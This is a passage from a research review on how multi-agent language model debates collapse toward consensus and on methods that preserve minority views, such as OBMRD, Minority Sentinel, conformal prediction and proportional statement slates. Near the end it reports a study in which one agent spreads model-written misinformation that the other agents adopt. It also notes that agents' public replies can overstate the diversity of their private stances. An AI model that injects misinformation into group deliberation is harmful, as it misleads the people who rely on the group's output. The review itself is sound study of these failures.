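The solo run works best as a reference if it starts from the same texts as the group runs. Fadel and colleagues generated the first round once and used it for both, so any later difference between the solo and group runs had to arise after the agents began reading one another's texts.

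Variance can mislead on its own. If the five agents in the hospital example move from 6, 6, 6, 6 and 2 to 5, 5, 5, 5 and 3, the variance falls by 75 percent, although no agent has changed sides. If the dissenter instead moves to 6 while one of the others moves to 2, the variance stays the same, although the dissenter has given up its view. Counting the agents on each side would show that the split remains in the first case, and following each agent separately would show the switch in the second.

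Checking the final text is the hardest step to automate reliably, as the imprecise summary scores in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* illustrate. There are usually few dissenting answers, so a small team could read them itself.

### Prompts and rules that slow convergence

Designers can already raise the temperature, mix models, require critiques or reward a model for serving each group of raters. Fadel and colleagues tested three further remedies that leave the language model unchanged and alter what agents see, what the prompt asks and which answers count:

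- **Private Anchor.** Each agent writes a private reply that no other agent sees, as well as a public one. A program keeps an anchor for the agent, a weighted average of its private stance and its neighbors' public stances, with 75 to 95 percent of the weight on the private stance. If the agent changes its private stance without giving a reason, the change does not count toward the anchor. The public prompt tells the agent to lean on its own view, and how strongly.
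- **Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate (OBMRD).** A program removes names, merges near-duplicate arguments, groups the rest by side and adds a note that the number of arguments is not a reason. If a side shrinks to 30 percent or less, the program brings back arguments that the agent's neighbors recently wrote for it. Each agent answers twice, with a different side's arguments first each time. Its stance changes only if both answers move in the same direction, and then only by the smaller move. An agent that has not moved for two rounds also has to respond to a devil's advocate.
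- **Role-Grounding Reasoning.** Each agent first writes a sentence about the issue from the everyday experience of its role, such as nurse or retiree, and must then reason from it. The prompt rules out agreement as a reason.

Suppose that under OBMRD, the dissenter in the hospital example starts at 2. It moves to 5 if it reads the parent's side first and to 3 if it reads that side last. The program would record a 3.

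The table compares the remedies, each tested in 108 runs. A run counts as one-sided if all agents that still had a stance ended on the same side.

| Condition | Variance in round 10 | Runs with more variance than without a remedy | Average round by which variance had halved | One-sided runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.113 | | 2.84 | 53 |
| Private Anchor, public replies | 0.179 | 65 | 3.88 | 46 |
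| Private Anchor, private replies | 0.169 | 68 | 2.85 | 36 |
| OBMRD | 0.226 | 84 | 3.95 | 5 |
| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 0.187 | 74 | 3.64 | 47 |

No remedy prevented the collapse, and the most effective one delayed it by about one round. By round 10, variance had halved in 84 to 104 of the runs, depending on the remedy, compared with 105 runs without one. Since the solo agents ended at 0.324, OBMRD recovered about half of the additional variance that groups had lost compared with those agents.

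More encouragingly for minorities, OBMRD reduced the number of one-sided runs from 53 to 5, so a smaller side usually survived, although with weaker opinions. In runs that had ended in complete consensus without OBMRD, adding it cut the typical distance from neutral by almost half.

Some of this follows directly from OBMRD's rules, because an agent that can change its stance only when two answers agree is harder to persuade with any argument, good or bad. Fadel and colleagues did not measure the quality of the arguments. OBMRD and Private Anchor also use the model that scored the stances, so the scores are not fully independent of the remedies. The researchers chose the 30 percent threshold because it was the only one of the three they tried that kept a minority side until the end.

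With Private Anchor, the agents' public replies took about a round longer to lose half their variance, but their private replies lost it as early as they did with no remedy. For a while, the agents showed more disagreement in public than in private. Anyone monitoring only the public discussion would have overestimated how much diversity remained.

The best remedy may depend on how long the discussion lasts. After two rounds, Private Anchor had raised the variance of public replies furthest above the baseline (by 0.148, compared with 0.109 for OBMRD). By round 10 its gain had shrunk to 0.066, while OBMRD's was 0.113. Fadel and colleagues recommend combining any remedy with a limit on rounds, because a delay helps only if the discussion ends before the collapse.

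Role-Grounding Reasoning made agents sound much more distinctive. A simple program could guess an agent's role from its text 74 percent of the time, up from 18 percent. But runs where roles became easier to recognize did not keep noticeably more variance, so a group can sound diverse without disagreeing more.

The remedies may not help groups that are already keeping their diversity, and may even harm them. In ten runs, the group had lost no variance beyond its solo reference, and adding a remedy lowered the variance in 35 of 40 comparisons. Much of this could be regression to the mean, because those ten runs probably ended with unusually high variance partly by luck, and almost any rerun would have ended lower. When Fadel and colleagues tested the same combinations of model, topic and network with other random seeds, the remedies raised variance about half the time. This is too little evidence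 to conclude that the remedies do harm, but it gives no reason to add them to such groups.

A more drastic remedy is to stop relying on the language model to remember what an agent believes. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, a program stores each belief as two counts, α for one side and β for the other, and the belief is α/(α + β). A language model reads each incoming message and rates from 0 to 1 how strongly it supports the first side. With this rating as e, the program updates the counts:

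α ← α₀ + γ(α − α₀) + e

β ← β₀ + γ(β − β₀) + (1 − e)

Here α₀ and β₀ are the starting counts, and γ, which the researchers set to 0.7, makes old messages fade. Suppose a dissenter starts with a belief of 0.9 and receives only opposing messages. Its belief settles at 0.49 if its starting counts add up to 4, and at 0.74 if they add up to 16. Without fading (γ = 1), the opposing count would grow without limit and the belief would approach zero.

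The tests supported this. In groups with some stubborn agents, the variance of beliefs ended at 0.053 with fading and 0.0001 without it. The topic was an invented policy on which the models had no strong leaning, so it is unclear how well the method would work on abortion or immigration. The designer also decides how stubborn each agent is, so a view survives because the designer gave it a large starting count, and its survival is not evidence that it stood up well to criticism.

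### Changing who is heard and when the majority wins

The remedies so far make agents less likely to change their positions. A system can also change which peers an agent reads. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced DEAR, which learns to do this without changing the language models themselves. After each round, a program measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. A small trained network then selects which peers each agent will read next, and another adjusts how randomly each agent writes.

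With Qwen3-8B, DEAR averaged 72 percent accuracy on mathematics and 74 percent on other questions, compared with 65 and 66 percent for ordinary debate. It also used about a third as many tokens. Choosing the peers contributed more to these gains than adjusting the randomness did. Wu and colleagues describe DEAR as a way to reduce blind conformity, but their main results, accuracy and token counts, do not show how often a dissenter kept its answer.

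A system can also let the models debate and then overrule the majority. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions independently and then debated for two rounds. After the debate, they were split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of them. The table compares four ways of handling those splits.

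| Rule | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the majority's answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always side with the dissenter | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| Let GPT-4o decide | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

GPT-4o read the complete debates and still overturned more correct majorities than incorrect ones. He et al. suspect that it shares the debaters' blind spots. Their own classifier estimates the chance that the dissenter is right without trying to answer the question itself. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as whether the dissenter held its position throughout, whether it introduced new arguments and how often other agents endorsed each side's reasoning. It overturns the majority only if the estimated chance is high.

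Because of this caution, the classifier rescued only 22 percent of the dissenters who were right. The reported gain may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each set of questions using the same data they reported results on. With a single threshold for all sets, the best gain was 1.1 points.

The classifier did best on school mathematics, where all 11 reversals were correct. On common-sense questions, where several answers can be plausible, three were correct and two were wrong. In mathematics, a dissenter can point to a mistake in the majority's calculation, which helped the classifier. Value questions have even less of this structure than common-sense questions do. The method also needs at least one dissenter to remain at the end of the debate, and many of the experiments described earlier ended with none.

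A system can also decline to decide. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, use conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of answers likely to contain the right one. It works in four steps:

1. Three different models debate, and each gives a probability for every possible answer. A program averages these probabilities.
2. On questions with known answers, the program records how much probability the group gave to the right one.
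3. It sets a cut-off low enough that about 95 percent of the right answers would pass.
4. On a new question, it keeps every answer above the cut-off. If exactly one remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none do, a person reviews the whole case.

For any round chosen in advance, the set contains the right answer at least 95 percent of the time on average, provided the new questions resemble the earlier ones. The guarantee does not apply to individual questions or to a system that stops as soon as one answer remains.

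On 4,158 exam questions, the agents ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer 586 times. The method flagged 82 percent of these agreements for human review, but it also flagged 32 percent of the 3,434 agreements on the right answer. Because the agents agreed on right answers much more often than wrong ones, about 70 percent of the flagged agreements were right.

The results varied greatly by subject. In law, the final probability cut-off was just 0.3 percent, so on average seven out of ten answers stayed in the set, and the system decided only 6 percent of questions by itself. In mathematics it decided 98 percent, but flagged only 11 percent of the wrong agreements. A much simpler rule, to act only if the top answer had a probability of at least 95 percent, did about as well overall. It flagged 79 percent of wrong agreements and 27 percent of right ones.

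### What could replace the right answer

DEAR, Minority Sentinel and conformal social choice all learn from questions with known answers, so they would need a new training target before they could be used on value questions. If that target were approval by most raters, for example, DEAR could learn to pair dissenters with the peers best at changing their minds.

One possible way to detect the loss is to measure whether disagreement survives. *Preserving Disagreement* treats convergence as a failure in policy debates, since their purpose is to show where different values lead. *EJAI* (2026) applies a similar idea to disputes about data centers. Two AI personas read the same evidence, and the second responds to the first. The benchmark scores whether their disagreement survives ("Non-Collapse") and how well their rebuttals are grounded ("Rebuttal Grounding"). A score like the second is necessary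 because two agents could preserve their disagreement by ignoring each other.

Approval is another possible test. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) evaluates an AI system's answer by whether people on each side of an issue approve of it equally. It proposes identifying the sides from data on what people think, so a position is included because enough people hold it, regardless of how plausible it is in the abstract.

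Conformal prediction could use a similar target by calibrating on the answer of a randomly chosen member of the public instead of the right answer. The resulting set would include that person's view 95 percent of the time. This would give some protection to a minority of 20 percent but very little to a minority of 2 percent. Even the larger minority's view could be missing from the set on a particular question, because the guarantee holds only on average. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but it would need only survey data.

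### Several statements instead of one

A system that publishes several statements can include a minority's view alongside the majority's. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed a way to turn n people's opinions into k statements. It guarantees, roughly, that one of the statements will represent any group of at least n/k people who share a view.

The method assigns each of n people to one of the slate's k statements, with about n/k people per statement. The slate fails if a group of at least n/k people would all rate the same possible statement at or above some level, but each rates their assigned statement below that level. Fish and colleagues call a slate balanced and justified if no such group exists.

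To build a slate of k statements for n people, a program looks for a statement and a group of n/k people such that the least satisfied member of the group is as satisfied as possible. It adds the statement to the slate, sets the group aside and repeats the search with everyone else.

Suppose ten people discuss the hospital bed. Six favor the parent, two favor the young adult and two want to draw lots. The slate has two statements, so each has to represent five people. The program first writes a statement for the parent and assigns five of the parent's supporters to it. That leaves one supporter of the parent, two of the young adult and two of the lottery. The statement that upsets none of them too much may be bland, such as "The hospital should explain its decision." The slate then omits both minority views but still meets the guarantee, because neither group has five members.

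When a slate of five statements represents ten people, each statement represents two of them. Three statements favor the parent, one favors the young adult, and one favors a lottery. A single dissenter would have no claim to a statement until the slate had ten, and it would then list everyone's opinion.

The guarantee does not cover every member of a group. A slate can pass with fewer than n/k of a group's members unserved, however large the group is. For example, it still passes if one of the young adult's two supporters gets a suitable statement and the other gets one for the parent, because one person is fewer than n/k.

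Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. GPT-4o read the opinions of 100 Americans, predicted how each would rate possible statements and helped write a slate of five. Another 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched each person to one statement. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. The mathematical guarantee assumes perfect predictions, but GPT-4o's were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. The guarantee also doesn't cover views held by fewer than 20 of the 100 people.

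The theory also shows that no method can guarantee a representative slate in the worst case if a model can read only slightly fewer than n/k opinions at a time, where n is the number of people and k is the number of statements in the slate. For 1,000 people and five statements, batches of 160 would be too small, because every batch might contain a statement that suits its few members perfectly and hides another with much wider support. Fish and colleagues consider such cases contrived. They show that random samples of a fixed size are enough if people's preferences have some structure, however large the population is.

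Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extended the method in a follow-up also titled *Generative Social Choice*, replacing the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. A group can claim space in proportion to its size. If nine people favor the parent, one favors the young adult and the limit is 100 words, the majority gets 90 words and the dissenter gets ten, enough for "Give the young adult the bed; they have lived less." The extended method also has a weaker guarantee that holds even when the language model makes mistakes. On four sets of opinions, drawn from drug reviews and a Pol.is discussion, it scored higher than four simpler methods on satisfaction and proportionality.

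Proportional slates can still be repetitive. In the hospital example, three of the five statements could make nearly the same point. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) adapts the guarantee to yes-or-no approvals and adds a version that also promotes variety among the selected opinions.

Slates look promising for repeated aggregation. If each of the five statements counted as one participant in the next round, the split would be three to one to one, the same proportions as among the original ten people, and a second slate of five could preserve them again. A view held by less than 1/k of the group lacks this protection and could disappear in the first round. The trials built each slate only once, so it is still unknown whether these proportions would survive several rounds with imperfect language models. A slate also only describes what people think,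 so the hospital would still have to decide who gets the bed.

### The price of protecting dissent

Any rule that protects dissent also protects mistakes. In the debates that He and colleagues studied, the majority was right about three times as often as the lone dissenter. *The Deliberative Illusion* tested a more dangerous case, in which GPT-4.1 played all the agents and one of them argued against the others using misinformation written by GPT-5. The false claims appeared in 59 percent of the groups' final outputs, although GPT-4.1 had identified every one as false when given the full news story. Requiring the other agents to keep returning to the dissenter's arguments could make this worse.

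This drawback should be smaller for values than for facts, but most disputes contain both. A system could ask agents to list their factual claims, such as the parent's chances of survival, separately from their value judgments. The agents could then revise the factual claims during discussion, while the system carries the value judgments forward unchanged. This seems feasible because DelibTrace already separates facts from positions for measurement, but many claims, such as those about what counts as a good recovery, would be hard to classify as either.

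Protection also takes time and money. Private Anchor needs four or five language model calls per agent in every round, compared with one for ordinary discussion. Conformal social choice sent 94 percent of law questions to a person for review. The delay might be acceptable for a policy that will last for years, but a patient waiting for a bed could die during the review. Hospitals could avoid some of the delay by settling the disputed principle in advance, when there is time to hear the minority.

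Small groups can also end up with too much influence. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* acknowledges that equal approval gives the smaller side more than its proportional share, and defends this partly by arguing that minorities often have less power. Boehmer and colleagues argue instead that when a summary gives equal space to a view held by nine people and a view held by one, it can mislead readers about how common each view is. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. A reader who wants to understand the arguments may need both views at full length, while an official who wants to know what the public thinks needs the proportions. A system could serve both by presenting each view in full and stating how many people hold it.

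A group's size does not determine whether its views deserve protection. A proportional slate would give a statement to any cohesive group that was large enough, including one that wanted the hospital to refuse patients of a certain religion. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* accepts that representing some positions would be inappropriate. But if a majority decides which positions those are, it could exclude a minority view that it merely dislikes.
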